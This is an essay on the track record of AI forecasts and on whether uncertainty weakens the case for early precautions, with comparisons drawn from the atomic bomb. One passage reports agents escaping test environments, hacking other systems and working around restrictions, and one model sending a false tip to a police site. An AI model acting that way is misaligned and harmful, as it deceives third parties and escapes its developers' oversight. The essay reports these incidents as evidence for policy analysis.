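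OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, in September 2026. Many of the experts who gave low figures had written that such problems need new concepts, which current kinds of model could not produce. That argument failed within a year. But other panellists gave low figures because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, so their answers are weak evidence of what they expected from AI.

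On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. After the Navier–Stokes problem was solved, superforecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

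Some of this error may have come from misjudging the mathematics rather than AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown colleagues a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still working through its 900 pages. If it is correct, the problem was closer to a solution than almost anyone thought.

People who expected fast progress also underestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own predictions along with other people's. He had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing company hype. Yet he gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He also predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult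 problems whose answers a program can check. AI systems reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

Todd blames part of this on how he read the scores. When a test score rises steadily on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20. A forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects two more will quickly fall behind the actual scores.

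### Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers also underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, which was 28 years too late.

AI researchers' forecasts for AI in general have also changed a great deal. In the summer of 2022, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave an even chance of this by 2060. Grace and colleagues repeated the question in the autumn of 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that the date had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

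OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. A post co-written by the journalist Kelsey Piper looks at several measures of how much language models surprised people in 2022 and 2023, and concludes that researchers, superforecasters and most others were surprised.

The move from 2060 to 2047 shows that researchers held the earlier view loosely, though not that it was wrong, since neither date has arrived. The forecasts also depended too heavily on the wording of the question to be treated as measurements. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines could take over every occupation instead of every task. The two questions are nearly the same, but the answer for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for tasks.

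AI researchers have not always underestimated the pace of progress. A 2016 survey asked 352 of them about 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events after ChatGPT appeared and found that, on the broadest summary, they had been "just right". But someone who relied on that record in 2022 would have been unprepared for AI progress over the next four years.

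### Biological weapons: the written test and the laboratory

The questions on the Virology Capabilities Test describe failed laboratory experiments with viruses, and the person or model has to work out why they failed. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most thought it would take until after 2030.

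According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey. The participants' forecasts were therefore more than five years too late, and models may already have been able to match the team when the survey was taken. Anyone with access to a good model could have reduced the error by giving the model the test.

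The same institute recorded the opposite error soon afterwards. In 2025 a non-profit called Active Site ran a trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. Active Site gave everyone the materials and very little instruction. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several language models from that summer, some with their biological safeguards removed.

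Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the share of novices who would finish all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

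These percentages correspond to five successes among 76 people and four among 77, so the trial was too small to detect a slight benefit or harm. Four successes in 77 are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 13 per cent, which is below both the median forecast of 27 per cent and the superforecasters' 16 per cent.

The two results are compatible because the written test scored the model's answers to an expert's questions, whereas in the trial a novice had to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, and then carry out the advice by hand. The virologists, who knew the most about this work, made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner.

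The trial tested models from summer 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. After learning the result, forecasters still expected some improvement. Their median forecast for the group with AI was 7 per cent if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. Those figures deserve little confidence, given how often people have underestimated new models. For the moment, there is strong evidence that models can give expert-level advice about viruses, but the best controlled test of whether such advice lets a beginner do the work found no effect.

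### Forecasts that came too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that such networks would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades this forecast as missed. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and in 2025 American radiology training programmes offered a record number of places. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

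His remark combined a forecast about a skill with one about a profession. Programs did become good at reading many kinds of scan. But radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis, and a program's good score on images does not remove the need for this other work.

AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades prominent predictions, lists three more misses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90 per cent of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site's only hit so far is the Olympiad gold medal. One out of five is a poor score, but the site grades only the most prominent predictions, so its score is not a guide to forecasts in general. Todd, who judges the company heads less harshly, reckons that events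 they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

The best-documented early forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over the work of improving AI during 2027 and soon become far more capable than people. The project has graded its forecast several times, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace.

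The scenario wrongly predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026. It also predicted that American companies would have better security than they had by then, and that the public would care more about AI than one survey suggests. Its revenue forecast was too low, at $38 billion a year for the leading company in September 2026, whereas Todd puts Anthropic's sales at about $65 billion. Its estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones was roughly right. The authors cite a measured gap of around four months, which they suspect is an underestimate.

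At the end of 2025 the authors published a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later than their old one had. By mid-2026 they had moved their dates slightly earlier again. They calculate that if progress continued at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, by mid-2027 a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had never fully believed the original model, which gave December 2028 for a similar milestone. His own median was 2030, which he now thinks looks closer to the truth.

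None of these dates has passed, so nobody can yet say whether the main forecast was wrong. The authors have instead measured how fast AI is progressing towards it. An error of 10 to 30 per cent in speed is small compared with the survey researchers' 28 years, or the MAUD Committee's forty-fold error about the cost of separating uranium.

### One year ahead

One-year forecasts have been much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, forecasters expected 40 per cent and the best score was 40.7. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, they expected 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. They did worst on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, where they expected 62 per cent and models reached 82.

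The largest error concerned hacking, the most dangerous of these skills, but a government that had planned for 62 per cent would not have been badly misled.

Simple methods also do well over short periods. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the existing trend or one that assumed no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. For AI, the no-change formula would have been very inaccurate.

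### The expert panel in 2026

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median forecast is 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039.

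The panel's shorter-range forecasts already looked too slow. Experts expected the longest time horizon, at 80 per cent success, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours. The median expert expected eight hours by 2030. At the doubling time METR reported in November, the horizon would grow from three hours to eight in about five months.

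Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) describes a February 2026 survey on when AI would beat the best human forecasters. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that by July the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI had probably drawn level. A year earlier, de Neufville had doubted that language models were even the right tool for forecasting. The survey had asked when AI would beat the best forecasters, not match them, so the February forecasts had not quite failed at that point. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions.

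After nine months of such surprises, the panel's rating of AI's likely effect on society by 2040 had risen only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale among the experts who answered both times. The experts may be right to separate test scores from social effects. Like most other forecasters, Todd expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and there has been none.

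### What people have already observed

Some AI capabilities that people debated as future possibilities in 2023 have now been documented. Hacking is the clearest case. By mid-November 2026, security researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, more than twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

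More known flaws do not automatically mean more harm, because the people who find them are often trying to fix them. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, but with the total doubled, that share amounts to roughly 1,400 flaws instead of fewer than 700. Repairs are also slow. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers.

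AI agents have also acted outside the limits their developers set. In December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic described milder cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it did no harm, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident.

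These incidents showed that models also break rules outside artificial tests, which a sceptic could previously have denied. They still fall well short of loss of control, because the developers could stop the agents, and Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The two-month delay in noticing the behaviour is more worrying, because nobody could correct it during that time.

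The mathematical results are harder to interpret as evidence of danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for two decades, called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams thinks that view could be completely wrong, because AI's ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The proofs do show that AI can do original work that many experts thought would need an entirely different kind of system.

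### What is still only a forecast

Nobody has observed a lasting loss of control, or a catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation. For these there are only estimates. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians under two assumptions about progress:

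| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a much larger one could happen.

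*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) had earlier objected that the panel's slowest scenario for 2030 was already extremely aggressive and described something close to AGI. If that is right, the slow-progress column can't be used to predict what would happen if progress stalled.

The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent, and members of the public gave 35 per cent. Experts and superforecasters gave an even chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, which implies an overall chance of about one in three by then. They thought cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure were the most likely causes.

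In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Their opinion is worth knowing because they have seen models that outsiders have not, but outsiders can't examine what persuaded them, and people who work closely together tend to influence one another.

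### Which questions the evidence answers

Sorted by the five questions about what a person can foresee, the evidence is strong on possibility and practicability and thin on effect.

| Evidence | Questions it helps to answer | How well |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs, hacking results and the virology test | Possibility in principle; practicability | Settled for the particular skill, because a working system has it |
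| Agents that left test environments or worked around restrictions | Possibility in principle | Settled for short episodes, open for a system that people cannot stop |
| One-year forecasts and extended trends | Date | Fairly well for test scores |
| Long-range surveys of researchers | Date | Badly: answers move by decades with new evidence or new wording |
| The laboratory trial with novices | Effect | Well for the models of summer 2025 |
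| Counts of software flaws | Effect | Partly, since they leave out how much damage attackers do |
| The measured gap between American and Chinese models | Whether rivals can follow | Fairly well: within months so far |
| Panel estimates of catastrophe; the beliefs of company staff | Effect | As a record of opinion only |

Forecasters of the atomic bomb knew less about their rivals' progress than AI forecasters do. In 1944 Bush and Conant could only guess how long another country would need to build a bomb, whereas anyone can now test a competitor's public AI model within days of its release. Outsiders can't do this with models that companies keep private.

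### From forecasting capabilities to forecasting harm

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether participants' accuracy in its 2022 tournament was related to their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the questions that had come due and compared the groups' estimates. The correlations were all close to zero. Accuracy was measured on only 38 questions, many of them not about AI, so the comparison may have missed a real connection. Still, the result gives neither worried nor relaxed forecasters grounds to cite their accuracy as support for their views on risk.

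In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risks of AI. The concerned participants, all experts in a relevant field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent, about 170 times lower.

Neither superforecasters nor experts have the better track record overall. Superforecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics more than experts did, which might be a reason to discount their low estimates of risk. But superforecasters were the most accurate group in the laboratory trial, where experts expected novices to do much better than they did. Experts have thus done better at predicting what models can do, and superforecasters at predicting what people can do with them. The risk of catastrophe depends on both, and on how defenders and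 governments respond.

Biological risk provides a more direct check, because experts said in advance how a new capability should change their estimates. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the virologists. AI then matched them, but when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group later that year, using a slightly broader definition of the disaster, the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3 per cent. After the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2 per cent.

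The two groups' answers may differ because fewer than half of the second group were biosecurity experts, and because the experts in the first study thought that good safeguards and screening of DNA orders could bring the risk most of the way back down. But the simplest explanation is that people do not know in advance how much a capability would frighten them, and that it feels different once it is an ordinary fact about a product. The estimates also vary widely. In the second survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range.

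Practice probably explains much of the difference. Someone who predicts next year's test scores finds out within a year whether the method works, and can correct it, as Todd did. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on predictions of catastrophe, including AI forecasters, whose success so far is on questions that are settled quickly. Alexander lists conditional questions (what would follow if something else happened) among the challenges that remain. A good record on capabilities is a reason to listen to someone about what models will do next year, but it lends very little support to their estimate of the chance of disaster.

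## Whether uncertainty weakens the case for preparing early

A government might decide to put off preparing for an AI catastrophe until someone can reliably estimate how likely it is. Physicists in New York faced a similar choice in early 1939, when they did not yet know whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction.

### Fermi's ten per cent

When Leo Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, he realised that a splitting uranium nucleus probably released neutrons, and that this might lead to bombs. He wanted physicists to keep quiet about it, and asked I. I. Rabi to tell Enrico Fermi so. Fermi, who had already thought of a chain reaction, answered "Nuts!" Szilard told this story on tape about twenty years later, and the transcript appeared as his *Reminiscences* (1968).

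Rabi and Szilard went to Fermi's office to ask what he meant. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that somebody could make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him those odds of dying, he would get excited about it.

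Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought the conservative thing was "to play down the possibility that this might happen". Szilard thought it was "to assume that it would happen and take all the necessary precautions".

Fermi was conservative about what to believe, as a careful scientist would be before measuring a chain reaction, while Szilard was conservative about what to do, like an engineer who builds a bridge to survive the worst flood in a century. These are compatible, because a person can put the chance at ten per cent, claim no more than that in public, and still take precautions.

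*If Anyone Builds It* retells the exchange and adds that Fermi reconsidered. Szilard doesn't mention this in his own account, and says their disagreement lasted from that day on. The exact words he reports deserve some caution, because he was recalling an argument in which he had turned out to be right.

The experiment that followed was cheap and is better documented. Szilard asked some wealthy friends for money, but they wanted to know how sure he was that it would work. A less wealthy friend, an inventor, lent him $2,000. Szilard rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in an afternoon. Fermi's group borrowed their neutron source and found them too. These results superseded Fermi's estimate of ten per cent about a month after he gave it.

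Secrecy also took little effort, but it failed. Both groups at Columbia University sent their results to a journal and asked it to delay publication. Fermi disagreed but went along with the majority until the team in Paris published, after which he saw no point in waiting. The head of the department decided to publish everything, partly because Rabi had reported that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results. Szilard had told that physicist himself and sworn him to secrecy. By then nobody at Columbia doubted that fission released neutrons, so more certainty on that point would not have kept the results secret.

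### The break-even probability

Rabi's remark was about probability and harm. A government also has to consider what a precaution costs and how much of the harm it would prevent. In the simplest version, a precaution is worth taking when

p × H × s > C

A precaution's expected benefit exceeds its cost when p × H × s > C, where p is the probability of the disaster, H is the harm it would do, s is the share of that harm the precaution would avert, and C is the precaution's cost. Dividing both sides by H × s gives the break-even probability, C/(H × s), above which the precaution is worth its cost.

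Suppose an AI disaster would cost $10 trillion, about a third of what the American economy produces in a year. The figures that follow are invented to show how the calculation works.

- **A cheap measure.** A programme of outside audits costs $1 billion and averts 1 per cent of the harm. If the disaster was coming, that saves $100 billion. The break-even probability is 1/100, or 1 per cent.
- **A costly measure.** A pause of several years in the most advanced AI development costs $2 trillion in lost or delayed benefits and averts half of the harm, which saves $5 trillion. The break-even probability is 2/5, or 40 per cent.

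At Fermi's ten per cent, a government should pay for the audits but not for the pause. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Audits | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1% | 40% |
| The harm is $100 trillion | 0.1% | 4% |
| The harm is $100 billion | 100% | Never worth the cost |
| The harm is $10 trillion, but each measure is only a fifth as effective | 5% | Never worth the cost |

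The audits have the lower threshold because they cost so much less than the pause, even though they avert only a fiftieth as much harm. The table also shows that effectiveness can matter as much as probability. A pause that averts a tenth of the harm saves at most $1 trillion and costs $2 trillion, so it would not be justified even if the disaster were certain.

A government has another option, which is to wait and act once the danger is clear. Call the share of the harm it could still avert by acting late s′. If the danger is real, waiting loses the difference between s and s′. If the danger is not real, waiting saves the whole cost of the precaution. Acting now is therefore better than waiting when

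p × H × (s − s′) > (1 − p) × C

The right-hand side is the expected cost of a false alarm. If audits would avert 1 per cent of the harm when started early and 0.5 per cent when started late, acting now is better than waiting whenever the probability that the danger is real exceeds about 2 per cent. If a pause would avert 50 per cent of the harm when started early and 30 per cent when started late, the threshold is 50 per cent. If acting late works as well as acting early, a government should wait unless it is certain the danger is real.

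The lead-time argument is that acting early works better than acting late. Bohr argued this way when he warned that a late approach to the Soviet Union would look like coercion. Someone who doubts that acting early works better can reject it without having any view about how likely the danger is.

### Whether anyone has a usable probability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI is reliable enough to use in such a formula. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident because they have records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and have a physical model for extrapolating from them. There is no such model for AI, so forecasters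 rely on their own judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12 per cent, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave practically zero.

A forecaster's record cannot settle who is right, as Narayanan and Kapoor show by imagining two forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. If the true chance of some catastrophe is one in a million, she exaggerates it ten-thousandfold. But such rare events make up so little of her record that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she is the worse forecaster by one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion by another. If the people who warn about AI exaggerate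 in this way, nobody will be able to detect it from their scores.

This is a good argument against treating any single figure as a measurement. It is a weaker argument against the break-even test, because a government needs to know only whether the probability is above or below the threshold, and sometimes even a very wide range lies entirely on one side.

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people. Even at $1 million a life, which is a low figure, the harm would come to $800 trillion. On the invented figures above, the audits would break even at a probability of about 0.0125 per cent and the pause at 0.5 per cent. The panel's median estimates ran from 0.08 per cent (by 2030, with slow progress) to 10 per cent (by 2100, with rapid progress). All of them are high enough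 to justify the audits. The pause would be justified at 10 per cent but not at 0.08 per cent, so the unreliability of the estimates is a real problem for that decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it is illegitimate for a democratic state to limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to banning a product because of a disputed forecast, but it has little force against research or talks between governments, because those restrict nobody.

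They still recommend policies that would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible, but they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader asked in a comment on the essay how anyone could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if the forecasts are so poor. The reader also suggested that the chosen policies should be helpful if the risk turns out to be high.

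The reader is right that doubt about p cannot show that a restriction is harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor need a separate argument that s is small or negative, and they have since made one.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025) that limiting powerful AI to a few companies or states would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They also argue that such limits would be nearly impossible to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread. They prefer resilience, which means acting before any harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does.

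Some of their measures would help however AI develops, such as research on risks, more technical expertise in government, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They call these "no regret" policies. Others, such as encouraging companies to release their models openly, would spread defensive tools but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They cautiously recommend these too, and say governments should be ready to change course.

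*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also written for the Knight Institute, argues that a government needs a stronger justification when it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process. By these criteria, the paper considers voluntary testing before release mild and a licensing system for every new model extreme.

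The nuclear precedent doesn't transfer well to AI. Nuclear controls have been enormously burdensome, but governments could enforce them to some extent because a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. AI has no equivalent material. Openly released models are only months behind the best ones, so restricting the best ones gains a few months, and the urgent task is to strengthen defences in that time.

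Building resilience also takes time. Hospitals and power companies cannot repair their software quickly, and laboratories that sell synthetic DNA need systems for screening orders before somebody tries to order a pathogen. So Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of the lead-time argument for defences but reject it for restrictions on developers. They admit that governments have neglected this work because it requires many agencies to co-operate.

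Resilience suits harms that a society can absorb and learn from, such as hacking, which has already happened. Resilience is less suited to loss of control, because a society that cannot correct an AI system may not get the chance to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that companies will not give an AI system important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. If they are wrong, resilience may not be enough.

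The policies do not depend entirely on their view of the technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, calls that view deeply wrong but says the policy conclusions may still be correct. Its reason is that slowing down would weaken a country's defences while its adversaries improved their attacks.

### Catastrophes that anyone can imagine

If H is large enough, the break-even formula justifies almost any expense, even when the probability is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal reward or punishment outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Some people who worry about AI count all the future generations that extinction would prevent, which makes H practically infinite. Anyone who can describe a sufficiently terrible catastrophe could then use the formula to justify almost any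 precaution.

The objection is fair against arguments that rely on a tiny probability of infinite harm. Rabi's argument relied on neither, since ten per cent is the sort of risk that people insure against, and the loss of a city or a country is finite. Although *If Anyone Builds It* warns strongly about AI, it also does not use the story to argue that every remote possibility deserves attention.

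Another protection is to examine s as strictly as p. A measure against an imagined danger may do nothing or bring the danger closer. One person may fear that AI will become hostile unless people treat it kindly, and another that it will become hostile if people indulge it. Both can name an infinite harm, but they recommend opposite policies. Without evidence favouring one of them, their demands cancel out.

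Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish dangers that are uncertain because the future is undetermined, such as nuclear war, from those they call speculative, where the true risk may be zero and further research could show it. Their example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and more observations then resolved the question. They also class catastrophic misalignment of AI, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, as speculative.

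By that definition, a chain reaction in uranium was a speculative risk in January 1939, because nobody had checked whether fission released enough neutrons to sustain one. That uncertainty was a reason to spend $2,000 on finding out rather than ignore the risk. Nobody has yet found an experiment on loss of control as cheap and decisive as Szilard's, so a government that pays for research may still have to decide before the results are in.

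### What false alarms have cost

In 1939 Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. They first planned to ask Albert Einstein, who knew the Queen of the Belgians, to warn her government not to sell it. Einstein eventually signed a letter to Roosevelt instead, and the fear of a German bomb became a main reason for the Manhattan Project. The United States spent nearly $2 billion on the project, but Germany's own never got beyond the laboratory.

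Szilard had mixed feelings even at the time. In a recording on the American Institute of Physics website, he remembers shaking Fermi's hand after the first chain reaction in December 1942 and telling him that it would go down as "a black day in the history of mankind". But he also thought the Germans had the knowledge and the people to make a bomb, and could force the United States to surrender if they got one first.

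The fear of a German bomb was reasonable on the evidence available in 1939, so acting on it was not obviously a bad decision. But the fear proved wrong, and the project was very expensive. It continued even after it became clear late in the war that Germany had no bomb, and the weapon remained after the reason for building it had gone.

The alarm over the "missile gap" was less excusable. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many American politicians and officials believed it was also getting far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1960, American intelligence agencies' forecasts ranged from about 50 to about 200 Soviet missiles ready to launch in mid-1961. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number seems to have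 been about four. The United States kept building long-range missiles anyway, and had more than 1,000 by 1967.

Both alarms were about what a rival had, which is usually the hardest of the five questions to answer about a new weapon. The technology itself was real. The United States responded both times by building weapons faster, so the alarms are stronger evidence against racing on a guess about a rival than against preparing controls. If the Allies had opened talks with the Soviet Union in 1944 and the bomb had then failed, the Allies would have lost some secrecy.

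Governments have also imposed restrictions because of false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. The American government feared that encryption would protect criminals, so it limited exports and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of these rules, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption. The restrictions did some harm, but officials could reverse them, whereas nobody could take back the knowledge of how to build a bomb.

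The cost of a false alarm depends heavily on how people respond to it and how easily they can undo that response. A rule that expires unless the legislature renews it has a smaller C than a permanent one, so its supporters can justify it with a lower probability.

### When uncertainty becomes reassurance

Some people find uncertainty about AI reassuring. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2023 that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil-fuel era had any real idea what it would lead to, and that nobody can foresee the results of AI either. He described existential risk from AI as a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine, and concluded that society should go ahead with developing AI.

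*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander's 2023 reply to Cowen, reduces this argument to two steps: the situation is completely uncertain, and therefore it will be fine. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for the earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, and they would not find that reassuring.

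Cowen might say that new inventions have never wiped out humanity, so the burden of proof is on those who think AI will. Alexander answers that the result depends on the comparison. Humanity has survived roughly a hundred major inventions since the start of farming. But by his count, a more intelligent successor species has appeared about a dozen times in human evolution, and each time the older species died out. The risk looks near zero on the first comparison and near 100 per cent on the second, so anyone who relies on either has to explain why it is better.

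The weakest part of Alexander's reply is his claim that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. He has just pointed out, correctly, that nobody can get a probability by listing a hundred possible outcomes and treating them as equally likely. Treating "disaster" and "no disaster" as equally likely is the same mistake with two outcomes. His own estimate of 33 per cent rests on years of thought about the subject rather than on ignorance.

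A better version of Cowen's argument is that if nobody can predict what AI will do, nobody can predict what restrictions on it will do either, and a government may delay great benefits or put the technology in worse hands. That is a reason to be wary of burdensome and irreversible measures, but not a reason to skip those that impose little burden. It is also a reason to be wary of plunging ahead with AI, which may be the hardest thing to reverse.

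In a 2025 essay for UnHerd, the journalist Tom Chivers compares the present with the early 1930s, when an educated person who followed physics could not have told whether Frederick Soddy or Ernest Rutherford was right about atomic energy. Chivers thinks such a person should have been significantly uncertain, and that anyone truly uncertain whether a technology could destroy cities should have been "a bit scared". He sees the same situation in AI, where Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio fear human extinction and Yann LeCun, the third of the field's best-known pioneers, finds the idea preposterous.

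People remember this disagreement because the optimist about safety was wrong, so the comparison benefits from hindsight. Physicists of that period also discussed a danger that turned out not to exist. Badash and colleagues report that in 1903 Rutherford playfully suggested that somebody might find a detonator that would set off a wave of atomic disintegration through all matter and turn the whole earth into helium. A layperson who worried whenever experts disagreed, or whenever one of them made a frightening remark, would have worried about both dangers.

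This doesn't undermine Chivers's conclusion, which is modest. He thinks that AI will most likely not kill everyone, and his view of policy is close to that of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants the law to make companies disclose how they test their models. Being a bit scared justifies about that much, and in 1933 it might have justified a small grant to look for an element that could sustain a chain reaction. Szilard tried to raise £2,000 for that search through the chemist Chaim Weizmann, who could not find the money.

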